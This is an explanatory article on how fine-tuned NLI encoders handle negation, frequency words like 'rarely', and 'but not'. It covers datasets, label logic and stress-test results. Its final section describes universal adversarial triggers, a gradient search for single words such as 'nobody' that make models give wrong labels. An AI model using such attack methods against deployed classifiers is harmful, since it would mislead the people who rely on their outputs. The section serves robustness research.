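# How natural language inference models handle "not", "rarely" and "but not"

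## What an inference test asks, and which models take it

Natural language inference (NLI), called recognizing textual entailment in older work, is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each test item pairs a premise, which the reader takes as true, with a hypothesis. The reader labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis must then be true, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if it could be either true or false. Researchers use the task as a general check on language understanding because the right label can depend on almost any part of a sentence's meaning, including word senses, quantifiers, tense and what a pronoun refers to.

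Adding "not" can also change entailment into contradiction while every other word stays the same, so a system that mostly measures how similar two sentences look will get these pairs wrong.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates each label using the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors", since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, since the caption does not establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick.

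The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same scene, because the caption doesn't rule out other pets on another couch. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if there was one boat and are neutral if there were two. Assuming that paired sentences never describe the same event would leave almost no contradictions except those involving sweeping general claims, while assuming that they always do would make a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradict one about someone's lunch. Negation has the same problem, because "A man is sleeping" and "A man is not sleeping" conflict only if they are about the same man. Tying every pair to a single photo mostly solved this problem.

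### Two datasets written by crowd workers

The photo captions come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues built with about 2,500 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers saw each caption without its photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each pair is labeled by the instruction the worker was following, so the three labels appear in equal numbers. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and final testing.

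For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without knowing the author's. A label chosen by at least three of the five workers became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% got no gold label. Neutral caused the most disagreement. A single worker's label matched the gold label 89% of the time, so when a model scores in the low nineties on this kind of data, some of its errors are on pairs that people dispute too.

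Captions are short and concrete, and they seldom mention what did not happen. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept the method but changed the premises. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and transcribed phone calls. For each premise, one of 387 workers again wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be and one that was definitely incorrect. The training data cover only five of the genres. The "matched" half of the test data comes from those five and the "mismatched" half from the others, which gives some idea of how well a model handles unfamiliar genres.

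MultiNLI is much better than SNLI for studying negation. Williams and colleagues counted negation in 31% of its development pairs, against 5% in SNLI. In one pair, the premise is "Met my first girlfriend that way" and the hypothesis is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." The gold label is contradiction, although one of the workers who checked the pair chose neutral. Negated pairs lean towards contradiction (48% carry that label), and a model can learn this habit of the writers instead of what the sentences mean.

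### How an encoder becomes an NLI classifier

An encoder is a neural network that processes a whole text at once and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every word's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors of all the other words. Training starts with pre-training, which needs no labels. The trainers hide some words in ordinary text, and the network learns to predict them from the rest. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task.

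*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out the method for the second stage that most later work follows. The model receives the premise and hypothesis as one sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between the two sentences. This lets attention run between the sentences in every layer, so the vector for a "not" in the hypothesis can include information from the verb in the premise. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the front marker's vector, *C*, as a summary of the pair, and in the smaller version of BERT this vector has 768 numbers.

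The only new part is a matrix *W* with one row per label, so for NLI it holds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, next to the 110 million that the network already has. Multiplying *C* by *W* gives three scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(label *k*) = exp(*s<sub>k</sub>*) / (exp(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>3</sub>))

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. The probabilities are then about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, and the output is entailment. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the gold label. If the gold label is entailment, the loss is 0.24, and if it is contradiction, the loss is 3.2. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, old and new, to reduce this loss. Devlin and colleagues ran through the training pairs three times in batches of 32, and each of their fine-tuning runs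 took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) used nearly the same settings in *LoNLI*, a framework for testing the reasoning of NLI models. Fine-tuning takes little computing time, which largely explains why there are so many studies of these models.

The label is the only feedback a model gets in training, so the model can learn any regularity in the training pairs that lowers the loss. Where the presence of "not" predicts the same label as its meaning, relying on the word's presence lowers the loss just as well.

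### The four encoders

Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced BERT in 2018. They pre-trained it on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the word pieces for it to predict. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another in the source, to help with sentence-pair tasks such as NLI.

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT with half the layers. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, initialized it with every other layer of BERT, then trained it to reproduce the probabilities that BERT assigns to all the candidates for a hidden word, which carry more information than the right word alone. It runs 60% faster than BERT.

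RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained better. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT was badly undertrained. They trained the same design on ten times as much text, in bigger batches, and chose the hidden words anew on each pass. They also dropped the task of judging whether one passage follows another, which did not lower accuracy on MultiNLI.

BERT represents a word's content and position in a single vector. DeBERTa (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate vector for each, and computes the attention between two words from their contents and how far apart they are. Its first version was trained on 78 GB of text, about half as much as RoBERTa.

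"DeBERTa" in a results table can mean either of two versions. He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, kept the two-vector attention but replaced the hidden-word exercise. In the new exercise, a smaller helper network fills the gaps with plausible words, and the main network marks each word in the text as original or substituted. The table below gives the later version. The parameter counts for it and for the smaller RoBERTa come from Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*.

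| Encoder | Pre-training text | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 16 GB | 6 | 66 million |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 12 | 110 million |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 24 | 340 million |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 12 | 124 million |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 24 | 355 million |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 160 GB | 12 | 184 million |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 160 GB | 24 | 435 million |

Differences in model size make comparisons harder to interpret. Tarunesh and colleagues, for instance, compare the base versions of BERT and DistilBERT with the large versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa. If the large models do better on "not", the cause could be DeBERTa's attention or RoBERTa's extra training text, but it could just as well be that they have more than three times as many parameters.

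All four designs are old for the field but still in use. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, a study of generative models on NLI, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) call fine-tuned encoders the gold standard for the task. They add that developers of generative models now mostly report results on broader reasoning tests, so published NLI scores for those models are scarce. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for sorting texts into categories without task-specific training, includes NLI versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 among its 38 models.

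Today, NLI encoders are probably used most for sorting texts into categories. The user writes each category as a hypothesis, such as "This text is about heart disease", and picks the one with the highest entailment probability. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applies this method to medical abstracts, where labelled data are scarce, and warns that any bias the encoder learned from its training corpus carries over into the classification. A faulty treatment of "not" would presumably carry over too.

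### Accuracy, and what a stress test adds

The usual score is accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model's most probable label is the gold label. Random guessing among the three labels gives 33%. Always answering with the most common label does little better, scoring 34.3% on SNLI and 36.5% on the matched half of MultiNLI, because the workers wrote equal numbers of sentences for each label.

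A specialised test set may not be balanced like that. If every gold label is contradiction, random guessing still scores 33%, but a model that always outputs "contradiction" scores 100%. A score on a specialised set is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its labels are distributed.

Even on a balanced set, a model can have a high average and a serious weakness in one area. Negation appears in 5% of SNLI's development pairs, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score 95%. In MultiNLI the share is 31%, and a model with 90% overall accuracy whose errors all fell on negated pairs would get only about 68% of those pairs right. These are extreme cases, but milder ones occur in practice. Sanh and colleagues report that DistilBERT keeps 97% of BERT's performance on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. The average falls only from 79.5 to 77.0, but on RTE, the small entailment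 dataset in GLUE, the score falls from 69.3 to 59.9.

In 2018, shortly before BERT appeared, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 errors that the best model of its type at the time had made on MultiNLI (*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*). They attributed 13% of the errors to words like "no" and "not", which made the model more likely to answer "contradiction". Someone would have to repeat this analysis by hand for every new model, so they turned the error types into test sets that a program can generate and score. They called these stress tests, after the engineering practice of running a system beyond its normal load to find where it breaks. Gupta and colleagues reserve such tests for models that already reach 85% on ordinary data, on the reasonable ground that people might deploy those models.

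One of the stress tests from Naik and colleagues adds an always-true clause to the hypothesis. The premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and it entails the original hypothesis, that the country's history has been turbulent. The test changes the hypothesis to "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true." The wording is unnatural, but the added clause cannot affect whether the hypothesis follows, so the gold label stays at entailment. If a model answers entailment for the first version and something else for the second, the added clause is responsible, because nothing else changed. An average score over thousands of unrelated pairs cannot isolate a cause in this way.

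The clause contains more than a "not", so a model might fail because of its odd phrasing instead. A larger problem is that a model that ignored "not" completely would pass the test. Naik and colleagues call it a distraction test, and they separate it from competence tests, where the right label depends on handling the meaning. Their competence tests covered antonyms and numbers but not negation. Testing whether a model can use "not" as well as disregard it requires pairs in which the word changes the label.

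## Deciding the right label for "not", "rarely" and "but not"

Anyone who adds "not" to a test pair has to decide whether the gold label changes. In most cases, logic is enough to do this without annotators. In situations where the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis is always true, a contradicted one is never true, and a neutral one is true in some and false in others. Adding "not" to a sentence makes it true exactly where it was false, which determines the new label.

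### What "not" does to each label

Here P is the premise, H is the hypothesis, and not-P and not-H are the same sentences with "not" added. The new label is easy to find when the hypothesis is negated. If H is true wherever P is true, then not-H is false wherever P is true, so entailment becomes contradiction. Contradiction becomes entailment for the same reason, and neutral stays neutral. The new label is harder to find when the premise is negated, because not-P describes situations where P is false, and the original label gives no information about those.

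| Label of P with H | P with not-H | not-P with H | not-P with not-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral (contradiction if H also entails P) | Neutral (entailment if H also entails P) |
| Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral (entailment if P and H cannot both be false) | Neutral (contradiction if P and H cannot both be false) |
| Neutral | Neutral | Any label | Any label |

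These rules leave out sentences that are always true or always false, such as "Dogs are dogs".

"Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal", so it contradicts "Rex is not an animal". If the premise is "Rex is not a dog", both of those hypotheses are neutral, since Rex could be a cat or a boat. Adding "not" to both sentences of an entailment pair reverses the direction of the entailment, so "Rex is not an animal" entails "Rex is not a dog". The label stays the same only if the original sentences entail each other, as "The shop is closed" and "The shop is shut" do.

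The bottom row causes trouble for anyone who uses a program to make new pairs by adding or removing "not". "Rex is an animal" is neutral towards "Rex is a dog", but "Rex is not an animal" contradicts it. "Rex is not a dog" is neutral towards "Rex is an animal", but removing the "not" produces an entailment. Both original pairs are neutral, so the original label doesn't determine the new one, and somebody has to read the sentences.

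The middle row depends on the distinction between contraries and contradictories, which matters a great deal for "rarely". Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. For example, "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is a cat" are both false if Rex is a horse. Contradictories cannot both be true and cannot both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) uses "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" as an example of contraries, and "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise" as an example of contradictories. The NLI label "contradiction" covers both kinds, because it requires only that the hypothesis cannot be true if the premise is.

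### Where "not" means more, or denies less

In conversation, people often take "not" to mean more than denial. "I don't like him" is strictly true of someone who is indifferent, but hearers generally take it as dislike. "I don't think it will rain" usually means that the speaker expects a dry day, but it is also strictly true of a speaker with no opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains such cases by a shared assumption that the speaker has decided one way or the other, so that denying one belief amounts to holding the opposite one.

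The effect is also lopsided, since "not happy" tends to suggest "rather unhappy", but "not sad" doesn't normally suggest "happy". The premise "Chris is not happy" with the hypothesis "Chris is unhappy" is therefore strictly neutral, but many sensible annotators would choose entailment. Test makers can avoid the problem by using nouns like "dog" or "dentist", since "not a dentist" doesn't suggest an opposite.

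Negating a sentence doesn't change everything a reader can infer from it. "Jo's cat yawned" entails "Jo has a cat", and people also conclude that Jo has a cat from "Jo's cat didn't yawn", although according to the table the negated sentence should leave this open. Information that the speaker takes for granted, like Jo having a cat, is called a presupposition. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020), the source of this example, labels the pair entailment with or without the negation.

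Philosophers have argued for over a century about why this happens. Bertrand Russell thought that "The king of France is not bald" was ambiguous, and that on one reading it is true because France has no king, so it does not entail that there is one. P. F. Strawson held that the negated sentence presupposes that there is a king, just as the positive one does. Strawson's view fits how readers interpret ordinary test items, so when a premise contains "not" and a possessive, the hypothesis that the thing possessed exists should be labeled entailment.

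### "Rarely" as a claim about a share

"Ana rarely cycles to work" is a claim about the share of her journeys to work that she makes by bicycle, and it can be true even if she sometimes cycles. Let *s* be that share, from 0 for never to 1 for always. "Rarely" is true if *s* is at or below a low threshold *r*, and "often" is true if *s* is at or above a higher threshold *f*. Suppose *r* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.4. Then someone who cycles one day in twenty rarely cycles, someone who cycles three days in five often does, and neither word is right for someone who cycles one day in four.

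The thresholds have no fixed values. "Rarely" means roughly "on few occasions", so the best guide to it is the linguistics of "few". Solt observes in *Why a Few?* that "Few Americans voted for Ralph Nader in 2004" is true even though a hundred thousand did, while "few students in my class" has to be a much smaller number. She defines "few" as "not a large number", where context and prior expectations determine what counts as large. "Rarely" behaves the same way. If Ana's brakes failed on one ride in twenty, we wouldn't say they rarely fail, but if she cycled to work one day in twenty, we would say she rarely cycles to work.

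The labels can still be firm, because no share can be below the lower threshold and above the higher one, wherever the two are set. "Ana rarely cycles to work" and "Ana often cycles to work" therefore cannot both be true, which is enough for the contradiction label. They can both be false, as with the person who cycles one day in four, so they are contraries. This also means that "rarely" entails "not often", but not the reverse.

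A gold label is safe if it stays the same for every choice of thresholds with *r* below *f*. The premise "Ana cycled to work on 3 days out of 20" with the hypothesis "Ana rarely cycled to work" fails this check because its label depends on whether 15% counts as "rarely". The pairs below pass, except for four entries that depend on a different question.

| Hypothesis | Premise: "Ana often cycles to work" | Premise: "Ana rarely cycles to work" |
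|---|---|---|
| Ana seldom cycles to work. | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Ana does not often cycle to work. | Contradiction | Entailment |
| It is not true that Ana rarely cycles to work. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Ana sometimes cycles to work. | Entailment | Disputed: neutral or entailment |
| Ana never cycles to work. | Contradiction | Disputed: neutral or contradiction |
| Ana always cycles to work. | Disputed: neutral or contradiction | Contradiction |
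| Ana does not always cycle to work. | Disputed: neutral or entailment | Entailment |
| Ana often cycles fast to work. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Ana rarely cycles fast to work. | Neutral | Entailment |
| Ana owns a bicycle. | Neutral | Neutral |

The disputed entries under "rarely" all depend on whether someone who never cycles also rarely cycles. Solt's evidence on "few" suggests that they do, though she notes that speakers disagree. If she bets that few students will come to a party and none do, she seems to have won. People also say "rarely, if ever", which would be odd if "rarely" ruled out "never". But a speaker who knew that Ana never cycled would normally say so, and a listener can reasonably conclude from "rarely" that she sometimes does. Neutral is probably the better strict label, but a test that marks a model wrong for answering "entailment" here penalises an inference people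 ordinarily make.

The entries under "often" follow the same pattern at the other end of the scale. "Often" is strictly true of someone who always cycles, but it suggests that they sometimes don't.

"Occasionally" avoids the first dispute. It is close to "on a few occasions", and Solt shows that "a few" is almost a mirror image of "few". "A few students came" can continue with "in fact, many did" but not with "in fact, none did". So "Ana occasionally cycles to work" entails "Ana sometimes cycles to work".

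The table omits the plain hypothesis "Ana does not cycle to work" because its meaning is too ambiguous. Sentences like "I don't eat meat" usually mean "never", and on that reading Ana never cycles to work. But a person might also say it of someone who cycles to work twice a year.

"Few" can also mean a small number instead of a small share, and "rarely" has the same ambiguity. Solt's "Few truly qualified candidates applied" can be true even if every qualified candidate applied, as long as there were not many. Similarly, if Ana goes to the office once a month and cycles every time, "Ana always cycles to work" is true and, in a sense, so is "Ana rarely cycles to work", although the table labels the two sentences a contradiction. A test maker can prevent this by stating the occasions in the premise: "On days when she goes to the office, Ana rarely cycles."

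### Why "rarely cycles" entails "rarely cycles fast"

Adding detail to a plain sentence normally makes it harder to satisfy, so "Ana cycles fast to work" entails "Ana cycles to work", but not the reverse. "Rarely" reverses the direction of entailment. Ana cycles to work on every day that she cycles there fast, so she can't have more fast days than cycling days. If her cycling days are few enough to count as "rarely", her fast days must be too. Therefore "Ana rarely cycles to work" entails "Ana rarely cycles fast to work". The reverse fails because she might cycle every day at a gentle pace.

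Linguists call expressions that reverse entailment in this way downward entailing, and those that preserve it upward entailing. *The Logical Form of Determiners* illustrates this with "some" and "no". "Some men run" entails "Some men move" but not "Some men run fast". "No men run" entails "No men run fast" but not "No men move". Like "no", "few" is downward entailing. As Solt points out, "Few students in the class own cars" entails that few of them own red cars. "Not" is downward entailing too, so "Rex is not an animal" entails "Rex is not a dog".

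One mistake when writing test pairs is to let the threshold for "rarely" change between the two sentences. What counts as rare for cycling may not count as rare for cycling fast, so the entailment holds only if the threshold stays the same.

The other way to make the sentence more specific is to add a detail that changes the occasions instead of the action. Suppose Ana has 200 working days in a year, cycles on 10 of them, and all 10 are among the 12 days when it rains. She cycles on 5% of her working days, so she rarely cycles to work. But she cycles on 83% of the rainy ones, so "Ana rarely cycles to work when it rains" is false. Of the two details, "fast" and "when it rains", only "fast" preserves the label.

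"Hardly" needs more care than "rarely" because it has two uses. Pellino (2024), in *Contrarian Hardly and the Approximative Adverbs*, distinguishes "Lauren hardly answered any questions", where the word means "close to not", from "This banquet space is hardly ideal", where it means plain "not". Pellino argues that "hardly" is a single word whose position in the sentence produces the two meanings, but for labelling they are separate cases. "Ana hardly ever cycles" behaves like "rarely", including the dispute over "sometimes", while "Ana is hardly a cyclist" contradicts "Ana is a cyclist".

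### "But not", and what "not" applies to

Labels for "but not" are much easier to decide. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) includes the premise "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer." It combines two claims, that Janet is a dancer and that Stephen is not. The word "but" adds a contrast between the two people and does not change when the sentence is true.

A sentence made of two claims entails each of them and contradicts the denial of either. So the premise "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer" entails "Janet is a dancer" and "Stephen is not a dancer", and it contradicts "Janet is not a dancer" and "Stephen is a dancer". It also contradicts "Janet and Stephen are both dancers". "Stephen is a singer" is neutral. These labels don't depend on a threshold or on what a speaker might be hinting at, so the form is very useful in a test. The premise contains both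 "Stephen" and "is a dancer", so a model has to connect "not" to the right name to reject "Stephen is a dancer".

The right label for "but not" is less clear in comparisons. The LoNLI suite from Tarunesh and colleagues pairs the premise "Evelyn is weaker than Billy but not Michael" with the hypothesis "Evelyn is stronger than Michael". The gold label is entailment, and the annotators agreed. Strictly, though, the premise rules out only that Evelyn is weaker than Michael, and the two might be equally strong. "Weaker" and "stronger" are contraries, so by the rules above the label should be neutral, but a model that gave that answer would be marked wrong.

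All these labels also rely on the convention that both sentences describe the same people and circumstances. The instructions in the study that accompanied *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* come close to stating this convention, describing the premise as "the truth and context" and the hypothesis as a claim to judge against it. Claims about frequency must also cover the same period, so tests should avoid mixing tenses. For example, "Ana rarely cycled to work last winter" does not conflict with "Ana often cycles to work".

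The label also depends on the scope of "not", the part of the sentence it affects. "Not all the boys left" is true if even one boy stayed, while "None of the boys left" requires every boy to have stayed. So the premise "None of the boys left" entails "Not all the boys left", but the reverse pair is neutral.

The scope of a negation is sometimes unclear in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "All the boys didn't leave" as ambiguous between "none of the boys left" and "not all of the boys left". With the hypothesis "Some of the boys left", the label is contradiction on the first reading and strictly neutral on the second. Since no single gold label is correct, it is best to leave the sentence out of a test or rewrite it with "not all" or "none".

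The same problem occurs with frequency words, where it is easier to miss. "Ana does not often cycle to work" contradicts "Ana often cycles to work". If the "not" moves after "often", as in "Ana often does not cycle to work", the sentence may not contradict it. For example, if 40% of days is enough to count as "often", someone who cycles to work on half of all days often cycles and often does not.

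Even the step from "none" to "not all" involves a choice. In standard modern logic, "All the toys in the box are red" is true if the box is empty, so "all" does not entail "some", and "none" does not entail "not all". Westerståhl, in *The traditional square of opposition and generalized quantifiers*, notes that Aristotle and most linguists today take "all" to imply that at least one such thing exists. NLI test makers generally do the same. This choice is uncontroversial when a sentence mentions "the boys" or "the balls", because readers assume that they exist.

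### The two readings of "some"

"Jo ate some of the cake" is strictly true even if Jo ate the whole cake. But listeners tend to conclude that some was left, because a cooperative speaker who knew that Jo had eaten all of it would have said "all". Linguists call this kind of conclusion a scalar implicature. The speaker can cancel it, unlike an entailment, by adding "In fact, Jo ate all of it."

NLI researchers have never settled whether labels should follow the conversational or the logical reading. An early definition, which Jeretič and colleagues quote, counts a hypothesis as entailed if a typical reader would infer that it is "most likely true", which favours the conversational reading. MultiNLI's instruction to write something "definitely correct" arguably favours the logical one, although nobody gave the crowd workers a rule for "some".

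Jeretič and colleagues built a dataset called IMPPRES to find out which reading models follow. It has more than 25,000 pairs, which a program generated from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The smaller part deals with scalar implicatures and uses six kinds of scale, including "some" and "all", "or" and "and", and "good" and "excellent". Each target pair has two labels, one per reading:

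| Premise contains | Hypothesis contains | Logical label | Conversational label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | Neutral | Entailment |
| not all | some | Neutral | Entailment |
| some | all | Neutral | Contradiction |
| all | some | Entailment | Contradiction |
| not all | none | Neutral | Contradiction |
| none | not all | Entailment | Contradiction |

Control pairs, such as "all" with "none", are contradictions on either reading. They test whether a model handles the words well enough for its other answers to be informative.

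The team tested three models trained on MultiNLI, and only BERT-large passed the controls. On "some" and "all", 55% of its answers fitted the conversational reading, 36% fitted the logical one, and 9% fitted neither. It gave conversational answers less often when the sentences contained negation. On "or" and "and", on adjectives and on verbs, BERT treated the weaker and stronger words as synonyms, so that "good" and "excellent" entailed each other, which fits neither reading. So BERT had learned something about "some", but not a general rule about what speakers leave out.

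BERT probably did not learn even that much from MultiNLI. Three specialists in semantics and pragmatics read 200 of the corpus's pairs, and at least two of them agreed on only three implicatures, none of them from "some" to "not all". Jeretič and colleagues suspect that BERT picked up the pattern in pre-training, from ordinary text whose writers expect readers to draw such conclusions.

The larger part of IMPPRES covers presuppositions, such as whether "Jo's cat didn't go" still implies "Jo has a cat". A model could pass this test by ignoring "not", so the researchers counted its answer only if it also recognised that "Jo's cat didn't go" contradicts "Jo's cat went", and that "Jo's cat went" entails "Jo has a cat". In the remaining cases, BERT judged at least 80% of the time that the presupposition still held under negation and similar operators.

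A template in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* shows how much the choice of reading can affect a score. It pairs premises like "Some of the balls are purple in colour" with hypotheses like "All of the balls are purple in colour". Tarunesh and colleagues included it in their test suite twice, once with the conversational label, contradiction, and once with the logical label, neutral. BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa all scored 100% on the first version and 0% on the second, because they answered "contradiction" for every example in both. Someone who saw only one of the scores would conclude that the models either had mastered "some" or had no grasp of it.

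The models also don't apply one reading consistently. In another template, a plate and some silverware lie on a table, Barbara asks for the plate, and the hypothesis is that she also asked for the silverware. The conversational label is again contradiction, and all three models scored 0% on it. With the logical label, neutral, RoBERTa scored 99.8%, so its answers fit the conversational reading for the balls but the logical one for the silverware. BERT scored 33.8% and DistilBERT 18.4% with the logical label. Since they never answered "contradiction", most of their answers must have been "entailment", which is wrong on both readings.

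Human annotators weren't consistent across templates either. The two who checked the suite agreed that "Helen hired some of the teachers" entails "Helen didn't hire all of the teachers". But for a version of the table scene in which Jane asks for the eyeliner, one labeled "Jane did not ask for the toothpaste" neutral and the other labeled it entailment. Two annotators are too few to estimate how most people would answer, but their disagreement is a good reason not to treat either label as the only correct one.

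A test maker can record both labels, as IMPPRES does, and report which reading a model follows. Or the test maker can word the premise so that only one label is correct. "Some, but not all, of the balls are purple" contradicts "All of the balls are purple" on any reading, while "Some, and possibly all, of the balls are purple" makes it neutral. In the Ana example, "rarely, if ever" makes both "sometimes" and "never" neutral.

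## Adding "not" to existing test pairs

Test makers can insert "not" into sentence pairs that already have gold labels instead of writing new sentences from scratch. What the test measures depends on where the "not" goes. If it has no bearing on the hypothesis, the old label still holds, and the test measures whether a model can ignore the word. If it negates the main verb, the label may change, so someone has to relabel the pair, and the test measures whether a model can account for how "not" affects the meaning.

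### A "not" that cannot change the label

Naik and colleagues designed their negation test after sorting 100 of a model's MultiNLI errors by cause. They attributed the largest group, 29%, to word overlap. The model answered "entailment" when unrelated sentences shared many words, and "neutral" when related ones shared few. They found no cause for another 26%, and attributed 13% to negation. In one of the negation errors, the premise is "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles", and the hypothesis describes the show as "no longer enthusiastically attended". The model answered "contradiction", but the right label is "entailment".

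If words like "no" push models towards contradiction, an irrelevant "not" should produce false contradictions. Naik and colleagues therefore added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. The gold labels survive because of how "and" works. "H and T" is true when both parts are true. Here T is "false is not true", which holds in every situation, so "H and T" is true in exactly the situations where H is:

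H ∧ T ≡ H

The label therefore cannot change.

To check whether people can cope with such odd sentences, Naik and colleagues gave three annotators samples from two related test sets. When "and true is true" was added to the end of the hypothesis, the annotators agreed with the gold label 91% of the time. When the clause was repeated five times at the end of the premise, they agreed 85% of the time, which is about normal for MultiNLI.

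The six models in the study predate BERT. They turn each sentence into its own vector and then compare the two vectors, so no attention runs between the premise and the hypothesis. Two years later, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a 2019 competitor of BERT, on the same files. The table gives accuracy in percent on the matched half of the data.

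| Model | Original hypothesis | With "and true is true" | With "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's recurrent network | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| Chen's recurrent network | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| Plain recurrent network | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Bag of word vectors | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 |
| BERT-large | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 |
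| XLNet-large | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 |

Of the six older models, the one with the highest accuracy on ordinary pairs had the lowest on the negation test. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing. This drop might suggest that "not" led the model to answer "contradiction" incorrectly.

Naik and colleagues found, however, that the models mistook entailments and neutral pairs for contradictions no more often than on the original data. The extra errors were false neutrals. Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowers the six older models' accuracy by about 17 points on average (middle column of the table). Changing it to "and false is not true" lowers accuracy by another 6 points. So roughly three quarters of the drop happens without any "not", and the rest could be due to "false" as easily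 as to "not", since the second clause adds both words.

Their explanation is that the extra words make the two sentences less alike, so a model that relies on similarity as a sign of entailment predicts neutral instead. This fits the results for BERT and XLNet quite well. Aspillaga and colleagues report that 93% of BERT's errors and 91% of XLNet's were entailments labeled as neutral.

Lower similarity between the sentences shouldn't cause the errors RoBERTa made, 85% of which were neutral pairs misread as entailments. It also doesn't easily explain a follow-up experiment on XLNet. Adding "and true is true" once to the hypothesis cut accuracy by about 20 points, but repeating the clause restored most of the lost accuracy, even though each repetition makes the sentences less alike. Perhaps the model treats a single empty clause as content but five in a row as filler, though nobody tested that.

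A low score on this test therefore shows that an irrelevant clause can cause the model to make mistakes. To attribute the mistakes to "not", a researcher also needs the model's score when the added clause doesn't contain "not", and a breakdown of which wrong labels the model chose.

### Single words that flip the answer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used a program to search for the word that would do the most damage when added to the front of every SNLI hypothesis, by pushing the model towards a chosen wrong label. They called such a word a trigger.

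The search starts with a filler such as "the". For a batch of pairs, the program computes the average gradient ∇L of the loss, where the loss is small if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. The gradient describes how the loss would respond to small changes in the vector *e* of the current trigger word. The program then picks the vocabulary word whose vector *e′* makes this quantity smallest:

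(*e′* − *e*) · ∇L

This linear estimate of how much the swap would change the loss needs only one multiplication per vocabulary word. The program makes the swap and repeats the procedure on new batches.

The targets were three pre-BERT SNLI models with overall accuracies of 85% to 87%. Adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis lowered their accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to between 0.03% and 0.5%, and one model labeled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. "Never" lowered accuracy almost as much. On neutral pairs, "nobody" reduced accuracy to between 0.5% and 14%. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell much less. The most harmful words there were cheerful ones such as "joyously" and "inspiring", which lowered accuracy by 8 to 19 points on average.

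These errors are false contradictions, unlike the ones that Naik and colleagues found. But the test has a weakness that the empty clause does not, because "Nobody there are animals outdoors" is ungrammatical and has no clear label. A reader could reasonably take "Never there are animals outdoors" as a denial, which would make "contradiction" the right label for a pair that used to be an entailment.

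That excuse doesn't cover all the results. "Championship" cut accuracy on entailments to below 1% in all three models. Wallace and colleagues also tried words that are strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, without running the search. One model's accuracy on entailment pairs was 2.26% with "no" and 1.45% with "tv". "Tv" has no negative meaning, but the crowd workers had used it much more in false captions than in true ones. "Nobody" has the strongest link to contradiction of any word in the corpus. The triggers are therefore good evidence that the models learned which words go with which label, but little evidence of how a model treats a grammatical "not" in the middle of a sentence.

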